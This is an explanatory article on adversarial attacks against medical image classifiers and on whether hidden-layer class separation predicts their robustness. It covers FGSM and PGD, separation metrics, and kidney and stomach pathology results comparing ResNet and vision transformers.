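# Class separation in hidden layers and resistance to adversarial attack in medical image classifiers

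## What hidden layers are and how image classifiers are attacked

A medical image classifier is a program that assigns a diagnostic label to an image, such as a microscope slide, an X-ray or a photograph of the retina. Most are now deep neural networks, which turn the image into successive lists of numbers before they produce a score for each diagnosis. The stages between the image and the scores are called hidden layers. An adversarial attack is a small change to the image, chosen to make the network err. The hidden-layer numbers for images with different diagnoses are far apart in some networks and overlap in others. Researchers disagree on whether this separation is related to how easily an attacker can change the diagnosis.

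### From image to diagnosis

Renal cell carcinoma, a kidney cancer, has three main subtypes: clear cell, chromophobe and papillary. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) trained networks to tell them apart on digitised slides of stained tissue. A whole slide is too large for a network to process at once, so they cut each one into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels, about a quarter of a millimetre of tissue per side. They also evened out the colour of the stain and labelled each tile with its slide's diagnosis. At test time, the network scored each tile separately, and they averaged the scores to get the result for the slide.

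One such tile enters the network as 786,432 numbers: a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. A hidden layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights learned in training, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. This produces a new list of numbers, which is the input to the next layer. The list that a layer produces for one image is that image's representation, also known as its features or embedding. A pathologist could rarely say what any single number in the list means, but together the numbers work as coordinates. Each tile is then a point in a space with many dimensions, and one can measure the distance between two tiles.

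The last hidden layer, usually called the penultimate layer, matters most here because what follows it is so simple. Write h for the representation in that layer. A linear classifier then computes one score per subtype,

z_k = w_k · h + b_k,

where w_k is a list of weights for subtype k and b_k is a constant. As Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) set out in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability. The boundary between "clear cell" and "papillary" is therefore the flat surface in the space of h on which the two scores are equal. To change the diagnosis, an attacker has to alter the pixels so that h crosses a surface of this kind.

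Networks differ in how they compute h from pixels. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters across the image, so a unit in an early layer responds only to a small neighbourhood, and the same pattern produces the same response anywhere in the image. Later layers combine these local responses over wider areas. ResNet50, the CNN in the kidney study, ends with 2,048 maps of filter responses. It averages each map over the tile to give a representation of 2,048 numbers.

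The vision transformer (ViT), introduced by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cuts an image into square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The network converts each patch into a vector, called a patch token, and adds information about its position. It also places an extra vector, the class token, at the front, which doesn't correspond to any part of the image. In every layer, attention updates each token with a weighted mixture of all the others, so information can travel across the whole image from the first layer on. After the last layer, the linear classifier uses only the class token, which has 768 numbers in the base-size model and in the kidney study's ViT. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that a ViT has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data, whereas a CNN has the two-dimensional layout of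 images built into every layer.

Many pathology systems now use a foundation model, a large network already trained on huge numbers of images. They keep its weights fixed and fit only the linear classifier for each task, so their results depend almost entirely on the foundation model's representation. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, typically needed less than two seconds to fit a linear classifier on class tokens.

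### How an attack works

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, define an adversarial example as an image x + δ that the model misclassifies and that lies within a distance ε of the original image x. ε is called the perturbation budget. Most studies measure distance by the largest change to any pixel value, so the attacker can raise or lower every pixel by up to ε. An attack is targeted if it has to produce a particular label and untargeted if any wrong label counts as success.

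The attacker's main tool comes from ordinary training. Training relies on a loss L, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, and on its gradient, which shows how L would respond to a small change in each weight. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels instead. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then takes a single step:

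x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

Each pixel moves by the full budget, ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues use a single linear unit to explain why such small changes do so much damage. If the unit has n inputs and its weights have average magnitude m, changing each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by ε·m·n. Images have many pixels, so the total shift can be large even when ε is small.

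Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the attacker takes a smaller step of size α, recomputes the gradient at the new image, and continues:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL)).

The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves any pixel outside the budget back to the nearest allowed value. With a budget of 8 grey levels and steps of 2, a pixel that starts at 120 reaches 128 after four steps and stays there if the gradient keeps pointing upward. Other pixels may reverse direction as the gradient changes.

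Resistance to FGSM alone is weak evidence that a network is robust. Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, tested malaria classifiers for portable microscopes, including a transformer whose weights they had rounded to 8-bit integers to save memory. The transformer kept 68% accuracy under FGSM but fell to 0% under 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.03. The rounding had only made the gradient misleading at the starting point, an effect known as gradient masking, and PGD's repeated steps overcame this.

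Both methods need gradients, so they depend on what the attacker knows. With white-box access, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute the gradient exactly. With black-box access, the attacker cannot see inside the network, and either submits many trial images and observes the output or builds the attack on a substitute network, since it may also work on the target. Grey-box access lies in between. Mądry and colleagues describe an attacker who knows roughly the architecture and the training data but not the weights.

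Researchers use the terms "black-box" and "grey-box" loosely. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) used a separately trained network with the same architecture as the target to build attacks they called black-box, but many would call these grey-box. Their white-box PGD attacks reduced accuracy to 0% on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin images. The attacks transferred from the separate network reduced it to 0.01%, 15.1% and 37.9%, respectively.

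Attacks built on one model can also fail against another. Hasan and colleagues built attacks on a small CNN and applied them to their transformer, which kept 81% accuracy even at ε = 0.1. But a different architecture doesn't reliably protect a model. Wang and colleagues computed one fixed noise pattern on a single pathology ViT, and it lowered another ViT's accuracy from 97.2% to 25.5%. On a set of lung and colon images, the same pattern lowered a CNN's accuracy from 92.8% to 46.9%.

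### Budgets on different scales

Interpreting a value of ε requires knowing the pixel scale. An ordinary 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, but most software rescales these values to between 0 and 1. Multiplying a budget on the 0-to-1 scale by 255 converts it to grey levels.

| Study | ε as given | Grey levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 20 | 20 |
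| Hasan and colleagues | 0.03 to 0.1 | 7.7 to 25.5 |
| Finlayson and colleagues | 0.02 | 5.1, if the scale is 0 to 1 |
| Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues | 0.00025 to 0.0015 | 0.06 to 0.38, if the scale is 0 to 1 |

The size of the budget in grey levels depends on when it is applied. Many networks also subtract an average from each colour value and divide by a standard deviation of about 0.225. A budget of 0.02 applied after that step amounts to only 1.1 grey levels rather than 5.1.

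The kidney study's budgets are very small. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that an 8-bit image discards anything finer than one grey level. If the kidney budgets are on the 0-to-1 scale, even the largest is under half a level, and saving the attacked tile as an ordinary 8-bit file would round the attack away. An attacker would then have to alter the pixel values after the software had loaded the image. The noise becomes visible only at much larger budgets. A doctor who looked at three attacked tiles at many strengths began to notice it at around ε = 0.19 for attacks on the CNN and 0.13 for attacks on the ViT, but these estimates are rough because they rely on one observer and three tiles.

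### Measuring the damage, and training against it

Robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that the model still classifies correctly at a stated budget. In a two-class task, a robust accuracy of 0% means the model misclassifies every attacked image, which is far worse than the roughly 50% it would score by guessing.

For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive image scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 means chance-level ranking, and 0 means every pair is in the wrong order. For three subtypes, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues used a micro-average, which pools the yes-or-no question for each subtype into one calculation. Because AUROC depends only on ranking, it can stay high while individual diagnoses change.

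Attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack works, but definitions vary. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues counted a success when the model's prediction for the image changed. Hasan and colleagues computed accuracy under attack only on images that the model had initially classified correctly. If a model classifies 90% of clean images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 20% of those, its accuracy under attack is 72% over all images but 80% over the initially correct ones. Comparing figures across papers is therefore risky without checking how each paper calculated them.

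The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the training images and teaches the network to classify them correctly anyway. Goodfellow and colleagues made this practical, since FGSM is cheap enough to run throughout training. On handwritten digits it cut one network's error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a problem with two nested parts:

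min over θ of the average of [ max over δ within the budget of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner part searches for the worst permitted change δ to an image x with true label y, in practice using PGD, and the outer part adjusts the weights θ to make that worst case less bad. Their network for small colour photographs reached 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried, which was much better than an undefended network but still far from safe. Hasan and colleagues estimate that the extra gradient computations multiply the computation needed for training by 5 to 10. Making a network robust also often lowers its accuracy on clean images, so a diagnostic tool would make more wrong diagnoses when no one is attacking it.

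### Who would attack a medical classifier

Money is the most plausible motive for an attack. Finlayson and colleagues describe a hypothetical future in which a US insurer pays for skin surgery only if an algorithm confirms the diagnosis from a photograph. A dishonest dermatologist could then add noise to borderline images to get surgery approved, and even a human reviewer would struggle to call the result wrong. They cite a real case of similar fraud, in which a Florida dermatologist was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. Insurers have the opposite incentive, and could alter mildly positive retinal images to avoid paying for eye surgery. A company running a drug trial could alter images to make tumours appear to shrink. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) adds that this kind of fraud may be harder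 to detect than manipulated diagnostic codes.

Finlayson and colleagues argue that an attacker would have reason to alter a scan slightly instead of submitting somebody else's. They note that retinal photographs and X-rays are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so software could catch a swapped image but not a slightly altered one.

People with a motive to attack a classifier do not always have access to it. According to *SoK* (2024), an overview of security risks in healthcare AI, clinicians usually have only black-box access and patients generally have none, while outside criminals tend to get in through known weaknesses in hospital image archives and outdated operating systems. Wang and colleagues think an attacker could tamper with images at almost any stage, for example by altering files in transit or making microscopic marks on the glass slide.

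### Noise, scanners and attacks

Images also change for reasons other than attacks, and the size of a change is not enough to identify an attack. Wang and colleagues added random noise with the same budget as their attack, 20 grey levels, and accuracy barely changed. The attack cut accuracy from about 97% to 12% on the model they had used to compute it. The argument about linear units explains most of this difference. Random changes raise the output as often as they lower it and largely cancel, so their typical effect grows with √n, while the effect of a matched perturbation grows with n. For a 224 × 224 colour image and weights of equal size, the matched perturbation has nearly 400 times the effect.

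A different scanner or staining protocol can shift the colours of a whole image by many grey levels, in much the same way for every image from one hospital. Unlike an attack, this shift isn't designed to raise the loss, but it can still mislead a network that has learned to associate a hospital's colours with a disease. Good performance under ordinary disturbances is also weak evidence of resistance to attack. The malaria transformer that PGD reduced to 0% accuracy had kept about 98% under the heaviest blur that Hasan and colleagues applied.

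It is an open question whether the distance between diagnostic classes in a hidden layer, measured with and without such changes to the input, shows how easily an attacker can change the diagnosis. One view is that separation explains resistance, because an attack has to push a representation further before it crosses into another class. A rival view is that resistance depends on sensitivity, meaning how far a small change in the pixels moves the representation, however wide the gaps between classes. A more guarded position is that hidden features carry information about vulnerability only under certain conditions, which a study has to state.

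## How class separation in a hidden layer is measured

To measure how an attack affects a hidden layer, a researcher chooses a layer, runs a set of images through the network and records the layer's representation of each one. The researcher then does the same with attacked versions of the images, computes a separation score for each set and compares the scores. Each step involves choices that affect the result, so two studies that both report "separation" may have measured different things.

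### Choosing the layer and the images

Class separation is usually measured in the penultimate layer. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, also measured it in earlier layers, using representations of small photographs at five stages of one CNN and eight of another. Some representations were too long for one of their scores, so they shortened them by averaging groups of values, which also blurs fine detail.

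In a ViT, the measured class separation can depend on whether the class token or the patch tokens are used. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) tested whether linear classifiers could use features from five ViT foundation models to tell chest X-rays with small artificial changes from clean ones. When the change covered less than 1% of the image, classifiers that used the class token did no better than chance, while those that used features pooled from local patches were almost perfect. These changes weren't adversarial attacks, but someone who looked only at the class token would have concluded that they didn't affect the network's features.

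Separation scores also depend on whether the network was trained on the images being measured. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, computed their scores on training images, where long training packs each class very tightly. Su and colleagues found that the classes were not packed this way on test images. A diagnostic tool is used on new patients, so scores on test images are the relevant ones.

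### Scores based on distance

To compare the scores on a simple example, suppose that a representation is a single number and that benign and malignant images are equally common. The benign values are normally distributed with mean 0 and the malignant values with mean 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. A boundary at 2 then classifies 97.7% of images correctly.

Real representations have hundreds of dimensions, but the ingredients are the same. Write μ_c for the centre of class c, which is the average representation of its images, and μ_G for the average over all images. Papyan and colleagues define the spread within and between classes as two matrices:

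Σ_W = average over all images of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ

Σ_B = average over all classes of (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ

In one dimension, Σ_W and Σ_B are ordinary variances. In the example, Σ_W is 1, and Σ_B is 4 because each centre lies 2 away from the overall average of 2.

The **Fisher ratio** compares the distance between two centres with the spread around them:

F = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²).

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two classes, so the example gives 16/2 = 8. *ProtoSeam* (2026) treats a higher Fisher ratio as better. *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2025) instead divides within-class spread by between-class spread for each class and adds the results, so lower is better. This formula gives 0.5 for the example.

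The **Davies–Bouldin index** pairs each class with the one it overlaps most and averages over the C classes:

DB = (1/C) · Σ_c max over c′ ≠ c of (s_c + s_c′) / ‖μ_c − μ_c′‖.

In the version that *ProtoSeam* uses, s_c is the average distance from the images of class c to their centre. For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, this is about 0.80, so the index is 1.60/4 = 0.40. Lower values mean better separation. In *Representation Quality Of Neural Networks Links To Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, Kotyan, Vargas and Matsuki (2019) use the similar name "Davies–Bouldin Metric" for a different measure, the root-mean-square distance of one group's outputs from their own centre. It has no term for the distance between classes, so moving two classes closer together would not change it.

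The **silhouette score** starts from individual images. For image i, let a be the average distance to other images of its own class and b the average distance to images of the nearest other class. Its silhouette is

s(i) = (b − a) / max(a, b),

and the score for a dataset is the average over all images. It runs from −1 to 1, and values near 0 mean that the classes are barely separated. A benign image exactly at 0 has a = 0.80 and b = 4.00, so its silhouette is 0.80.

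**NC1** takes its name from neural collapse, the tendency of each class to shrink towards a single point late in training. Papyan and colleagues compute it as

NC1 = Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C,

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix and † marks the pseudo-inverse, a form of inverse that ignores directions in which the centres don't differ. They read it as noise divided by signal, so lower is better. In the example it is (1/4)/2 = 0.125. Su and colleagues leave out the division by C, which would make it 0.25.

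### Scores based on accuracy

Class separation can also be measured by how accurately a simple classifier sorts the representations. **Nearest-class-centre accuracy** is the share of images whose representation lies closer to the centre of their own class than to the centre of any other. **Linear-probe accuracy** is the accuracy of a linear classifier fitted to the representations, like the classifiers that pathology systems fit on top of a foundation model. In the example, both methods put the boundary at 2 and score 97.7%.

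A probe has to be tested on images that were not used to fit it. With 2,048 features and 450 images, a linear classifier can almost always separate the images it was fitted on, even if their labels are random.

Either method can measure separation under attack in two ways. A **fixed readout** applies centres or weights computed from clean images to attacked ones. A **refitted readout** recomputes them from attacked images. The network's own final classifier is a fixed readout of the penultimate layer, and its accuracy on attacked images is the robust accuracy. Su and colleagues kept the clean centres when they measured nearest-class-centre accuracy under attack, but recomputed the centres from attacked images for NC1.

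### Two attacks on the example

Suppose an attacker can change only malignant images and lowers the representation of each by 3. The malignant class then has a mean of 1, and its standard deviation remains 1. If the boundary stays at 2, only the malignant images that started above 5, about 16% of the class, are still classified correctly. Benign images are unaffected, so overall accuracy is 56.8%. Refitting the readout would move the boundary to 0.5 and raise accuracy to 69.1%.

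Now suppose that a stronger attacker swaps the classes, raising every benign value by 4 and lowering every malignant value by 4.

| Measure | Clean | Malignant class shifted to 1 | Classes swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between centres | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Standard deviation within each class | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fisher ratio (higher is better) | 8 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Davies–Bouldin index (lower is better) | 0.40 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
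| NC1 (lower is better) | 0.125 | 2 | 0.125 |
| Accuracy, refitted readout | 97.7% | 69.1% | 97.7% |
| Accuracy, fixed readout | 97.7% | 56.8% | 2.3% |

All the measures detect the shift. After the swap, however, every separation score and the accuracy of a refitted readout are the same as before the attack, even though the network gets almost every diagnosis wrong. This is because separation scores depend on how far apart the groups are, not on which side of the boundary each group lies.

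The refitted readout measures how much diagnostic information remains in the representation after an attack, but only the fixed readout shows whether the attack changed the diagnosis. A working system couldn't rely on a readout refitted to altered images, because it can't tell which images someone has altered. If half the images were clean and half swapped, each diagnosis would have half its images at 0 and half at 4, and no readout could be more than 50% accurate.

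Su and colleagues produced something close to the swap in real networks. They took photographs from ten classes and attacked each one so that the network would assign it to the next class in the list, or to the first class if it came from the last. Every attack succeeded. The attacked images again formed groups whose centres pointed in nearly the same directions as the original class centres, though the groups were looser and their distances from the overall average varied.

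Most attacks are untargeted and scatter each class's images over several wrong classes, so the score depends on whether images are grouped by true diagnosis or by the network's prediction. Suppose an attack moves a random half of each class in the example to the other class's side. If the images are grouped by true diagnosis, both classes now have a mean of 2 and a variance of 5 instead of 1, so they overlap completely. Grouping the same images by prediction gives two tight clusters almost identical to the clean ones. In Su and colleagues' untargeted attacks, images grouped by true label showed no orderly structure, but the groups defined by prediction lay close in direction to the clean class centres.

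Groups can also come from a clustering algorithm, as in one of the checks in *PairCLIP-SWA* (2026), a study of deepfake detection. A good score then means that the representations form clusters, which may not match the classes. It is therefore hard to interpret a separation score under attack without knowing which labels the study used, or an accuracy figure without knowing whether the readout was fixed or refitted.

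Separation scores measured only on clean images can also be misleading. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues trained several networks on small photographs, attacked them with PGD at 8 grey levels, and measured a version of the Fisher ratio in which lower is better. On clean images, the undefended network had the best ratio, 0.029, compared with 0.082 for a network with standard adversarial training. Under attack, the undefended network's ratio rose to 0.597 and its accuracy fell to 0%. The adversarially trained network's ratio rose only to 0.161, and it kept 52.75% accuracy.

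### Feature displacement

The scores so far describe whole classes. Feature displacement describes what happens to a single image:

D(x) = ‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖,

which is the distance that its representation moves under attack. In the example, the shift moves each malignant image by 3 and each benign image by 0, while the swap moves every image by 4.

The centre and spread of a class can stay exactly the same even though its members have moved a long way. This would happen if an attack made malignant images trade places with one another, and only the displacements would show the change. However, displacement measures only how far images move, not in which direction. Moving the malignant class from 4 to 8 gives the same displacement as the swap, but it makes those diagnoses more secure.

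Displacement is therefore most informative next to the feature margin, the distance from a representation to the nearest decision boundary. For a linear classifier and an image that it assigns to class y, the margin is

m(x) = min over k ≠ y of (z_y − z_k) / ‖w_y − w_k‖,

where z and w are the scores and weights of the final layer. If D(x) is smaller than m(x), the prediction cannot change. If it is larger, the prediction changes only if the movement takes the representation across a boundary. A malignant image at 4 has a margin of 2, so a shift of 3 towards the boundary changes its diagnosis. An image at 5.5 has a margin of 3.5 and survives.

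### Scale and dimension

Raw distances depend on the arbitrary scale of a network's representations. Multiplying every representation by 10 and dividing the final weights by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged, but in the example it raises the distance between centres from 4 to 40 and the displacement under the shift from 3 to 30. Comparing raw distances between networks therefore doesn't reliably show which one separates the classes better or is more stable.

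Ratios avoid this problem. *ProtoSeam* notes that its five separation measures, which include the Fisher ratio, the silhouette and the Davies–Bouldin index, don't change when all features are multiplied by the same number. One can likewise divide displacement by the distance between class centres. Dividing it by the length of h is less safe, because adding a constant to every representation changes that length even when the constants b_k are adjusted to keep the predictions the same.

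A ratio can still mislead if the class centres are not computed from the images' representations. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues also computed a separation-to-compactness ratio, which divides the distance from each class centre to the nearest other centre by the average distance of the class's images from their own centre. For the existing defences they compared, they used the final classifier's weights as the centres. In one adversarially trained network, this ratio rose under attack from 0.332 to 1.103, an apparent improvement, while the Fisher ratio got worse and accuracy fell from 80% to 51%. Attacking an image doesn't change the weights, so the ratio must have risen because the attacked representations lay closer to the weights of their true class. The attack may have shortened the representations, which can bring them closer to the weights without making them easier to classify.

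Noise in extra dimensions can also worsen the silhouette and the Davies–Bouldin index without making the classes harder to separate. Adding 767 features of random noise, each with a standard deviation of 1, to the one-dimensional example gives 768 features, as in a base-size ViT. A linear classifier can ignore the noise and still reach 97.7% accuracy. The typical distance is now about 39.2 between two images of the same class and about 39.4 between images of different classes. The silhouette drops to about 0.005, and the Davies–Bouldin index rises from 0.40 to about 14. With 2,048 features, as in ResNet50, the silhouette would be about 0.002. NC1 stays at 0.125 if there are enough images to estimate the class centres well, because it counts only the spread along directions in which the centres differ.

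This is an extreme case, because real features are rarely pure noise. But *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review of methods for drawing such data, describes the same tendency for distances in many dimensions to become nearly equal. A comparison between a CNN with 2,048 features and a ViT with 768 is therefore doubtful even when it uses ratios. It is safer to compare each network's score under attack with its own clean score, and to also report accuracy with a fixed readout, because accuracy means the same thing in any number of dimensions.

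### Two-dimensional pictures

Many papers show separation as a scatter plot with one dot per image. Any method that reduces hundreds of dimensions to two discards some information, and the common methods discard different information.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the data vary most and plots the first two. The projection is linear, so distances in the plot are real distances with the other directions left out. But the directions of greatest variation may be unrelated to the diagnosis. In the example, the diagnostic feature has a total variance of 5. If we add two features for stain strength and brightness, each with a variance of 9, PCA plots those two. The classes then overlap completely in the plot, although a linear classifier on all three features is 97.7% accurate. De Bodt and colleagues show a real case with human genetic data, where groups overlapped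 in the first two components, which held only 5.8% of the total variance, but separated in the third.

t-SNE and UMAP try to keep each point's nearest neighbours close to it and give up on preserving larger distances. They are good at revealing groups, but de Bodt and colleagues warn that the gaps between groups in such plots don't indicate the distances in the original data. UMAP pulls neighbours together more strongly than t-SNE, so its clusters look tighter.

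Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that the strength of clusters can't be inferred from a t-SNE plot. For any dataset with well-separated clusters, there is another with a silhouette arbitrarily close to zero that produces exactly the same plots. This is because adding a constant to every squared distance doesn't change t-SNE's output. Suppose the squared distances are 1 within classes and 16 between them, so that images of different classes are four times as far apart as images of the same class. Adding 1,000 to each squared distance makes the distances themselves differ by less than 1%, but the plot stays the same.

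They also proved the converse, that nearly identical datasets can produce very different plots. In one test, they very slightly changed the distances between 200 points that were all the same distance apart, and the plots looked strikingly different. In another, two clear clusters disappeared from the plot when they added a single point. Separate t-SNE plots of clean and attacked images are therefore poor evidence of what an attack did, because some of the visible difference may come from the plotting method.

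Distances measured on a plot include these distortions. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues reduced the representations of their CNN and ViT to two PCA components and rescaled each component to run from 0 to 1. They then measured the distance from tiles to their class centres and the distance between the centres. The rescaling puts both networks on the same numerical range, but it also gives a component with little variance the same range as one with much more, and it makes every distance depend on the most extreme tiles. If the values in the one-dimensional example run from −3 to 7, the distance between centres becomes 0.4. One stray tile at 17 would halve it to 0.2, even though the classes had barely changed.

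De Bodt and colleagues advise against any further analysis of two-dimensional plots. *PairCLIP-SWA* nevertheless measures the distance between real and fake images after t-SNE, though it adds the silhouette and the Davies–Bouldin index on the full 768 features as a check. *Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping* (2026), which covers recognizing rare diseases from photographs of faces, takes the safer approach of computing all its separation scores from the original 512 features and using PCA and UMAP only for illustration.

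## The view that well-separated classes explain resistance to attack

The simplest explanation of why some classifiers resist attack is that they separate the classes well. If each class forms a tight group far from the others, most images are a long way from any decision boundary, and an attack has to move them further to change the diagnosis. A developer could then judge a network's resistance from clean images, without running any attacks.

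In the one-dimensional example, benign values centre on 0 and malignant values on 4, with a standard deviation of 1 and a boundary at 2. An attack that lowers every malignant value by 1.5 leaves 69% of malignant images correctly classified. If the standard deviation were half as large, the same attack would leave 84% correctly classified. If the standard deviation were still 1 but the centres were 8 apart, with the boundary at 4, it would leave 99% correctly classified.

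This argument assumes the attack moves representations equally far in each case. Suppose the network with centres 8 apart also reacts more strongly to the pixels, so that the same attack lowers malignant values by 3.5. Again only 69% survive, so the wider gap adds no resistance. The view therefore depends on the empirical claim that networks differ more in how well they separate classes than in how far an attack moves their representations, as well as on a geometric claim.

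If this view is correct, then among networks with equal accuracy on clean images, those with better class separation should be harder to attack. Within a single network, the classes or images furthest from a boundary should need the largest changes to be misclassified. The main medical evidence, from the kidney study by Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues, compares whole networks.

### Attacks on kidney and stomach cancer classifiers

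Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues trained their kidney classifiers on slides from 897 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive, and tested them on slides from 249 patients from Aachen. They also trained classifiers to tell diffuse from intestinal stomach cancer, using 191 patients from the same archive, and tested them on 249 patients from Bern. They drew 100 random tiles from each slide, balanced the classes before training and repeated every experiment five times with different random seeds.

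The main comparison was between ResNet50 and a ViT. On clean slides the two performed about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.960 for ResNet50 and 0.958 for the ViT on kidney cancer, and 0.782 and 0.768 on stomach cancer. Any difference under attack was therefore not due to one network being better at the task. The table shows the effect of PGD at three budgets, with ε in thousandths.

| Task and network | Clean | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.75 | ε = 1.5 |
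|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney, ResNet | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| Kidney, ViT | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| Kidney, ResNet with adversarial training | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| Kidney, ViT with adversarial training | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |
| Stomach, ResNet | 0.782 | 0.380 | 0.029 | 0.000 |
| Stomach, ResNet with adversarial training | 0.754 | 0.731 | 0.679 | 0.595 |
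| Stomach, ViT with adversarial training | 0.737 | 0.724 | 0.699 | 0.657 |

On kidney slides, the undefended ViT lost much less performance than the undefended ResNet. The p-values for the difference were 0.06, 0.04 and 0.01 from the smallest attack budget to the largest. They come from five runs per network and are not corrected for the number of comparisons, so the gap at the smallest budget could be due to chance. On stomach slides, the undefended ViT also did better than ResNet at every budget, with p-values of 0.01 or less.

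The stomach results give the separation view some support that doesn't depend on comparing architectures. At the smallest attack budget, the same kind of network's AUROC fell by 0.04 on kidney slides and 0.40 on stomach slides. The stomach classes overlapped much more in the network's scores before any attack, so a small change was enough to misclassify many slides. But the stomach networks also had about a fifth as many training patients, and AUROC can fall further in the two-class stomach task than in the three-class kidney task. When an attack moves all of the probability to a wrong class, AUROC falls to 0 with two classes but only to about 0.25 with three.

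The class swap also occurred in a real case. At the largest attack budget, ResNet had an AUROC of 0.000, which means its scores separated the two types of stomach cancer perfectly, but in reverse. A separation measure applied to those scores would have shown better separation than on the clean slides.

### How often single tiles changed

Slide-level AUROC averages over many tiles, so Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues also counted how many of 450 kidney tiles had their predicted class change. They added a third network, BiT, a larger ResNet50 variant pretrained on more images, to check whether size or pretraining explained the ViT's advantage.

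They used FGSM, PGD and four other attacks. FAB (fast adaptive boundary) also uses gradients, but to find the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. Square needs no gradients. It changes square patches at random positions and checks the effect on the output. AutoAttack combines PGD, FAB and Square. AdvDrop removes fine detail from the image instead of adding noise. The table gives the success rates of every attack except AdvDrop on undefended networks, in the order ResNet / BiT / ViT, with ε again in thousandths.

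| Attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.75 | ε = 1.5 | ε = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 13.3 / 16.4 / 2.2% | 32.7 / 35.6 / 6.4% | 46.0 / 46.0 / 12.9% | 64.2 / 62.0 / 55.1% |
| PGD | 14.4 / 16.2 / 2.2% | 34.7 / 33.8 / 7.3% | 50.2 / 45.6 / 14.4% | 64.0 / 63.3 / 60.9% |
| Square | 5.8 / 2.2 / 0.6% | 13.6 / 7.6 / 2.0% | 24.0 / 15.8 / 3.1% | 54.9 / 58.0 / 55.8% |
| FAB | 12.7 / 19.8 / 2.0% | 29.8 / 43.6 / 6.0% | 44.4 / 56.4 / 12.0% | 52.0 / 58.0 / 55.1% |
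| AutoAttack | 13.6 / 19.8 / 2.0% | 33.1 / 44.4 / 6.4% | 48.7 / 56.9 / 13.3% | 54.9 / 58.0 / 55.8% |

At the three small budgets, every attack succeeded least often against the ViT. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues described ViTs as "orders of magnitude more robust" in both their March 2022 preprint and the published abstract, but the table shows a smaller gap. Attacks succeeded between 3.5 and about 10 times as often against ResNet as against the ViT. For the four attacks other than Square, the ratio fell from between 6 and 7 at the smallest budget to under 4 at ε = 1.5.

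Comparing budgets gives a similar result. PGD changed 14.4% of ResNet's tiles at ε = 0.25 and 14.4% of the ViT's at ε = 1.5, so it needed six times the budget to have the same effect on the ViT. The results for FGSM, FAB and AutoAttack match almost as closely at these budgets. The ViT's advantage is substantial, but both budgets are below half a grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

At ε = 0.1, the ViT's advantage was almost gone. PGD changed the predicted class of 64.0% of tiles for ResNet and 60.9% for the ViT, and ResNet did slightly better than the ViT under Square, FAB and AutoAttack. These rates probably understate the damage. AutoAttack includes PGD, yet it had a lower success rate than PGD alone, and it matched Square exactly on all three networks. This would happen if AutoAttack and Square attacked only the tiles that the network had classified correctly, and changed all of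 them. PGD could score higher by also moving tiles from one wrong class to another.

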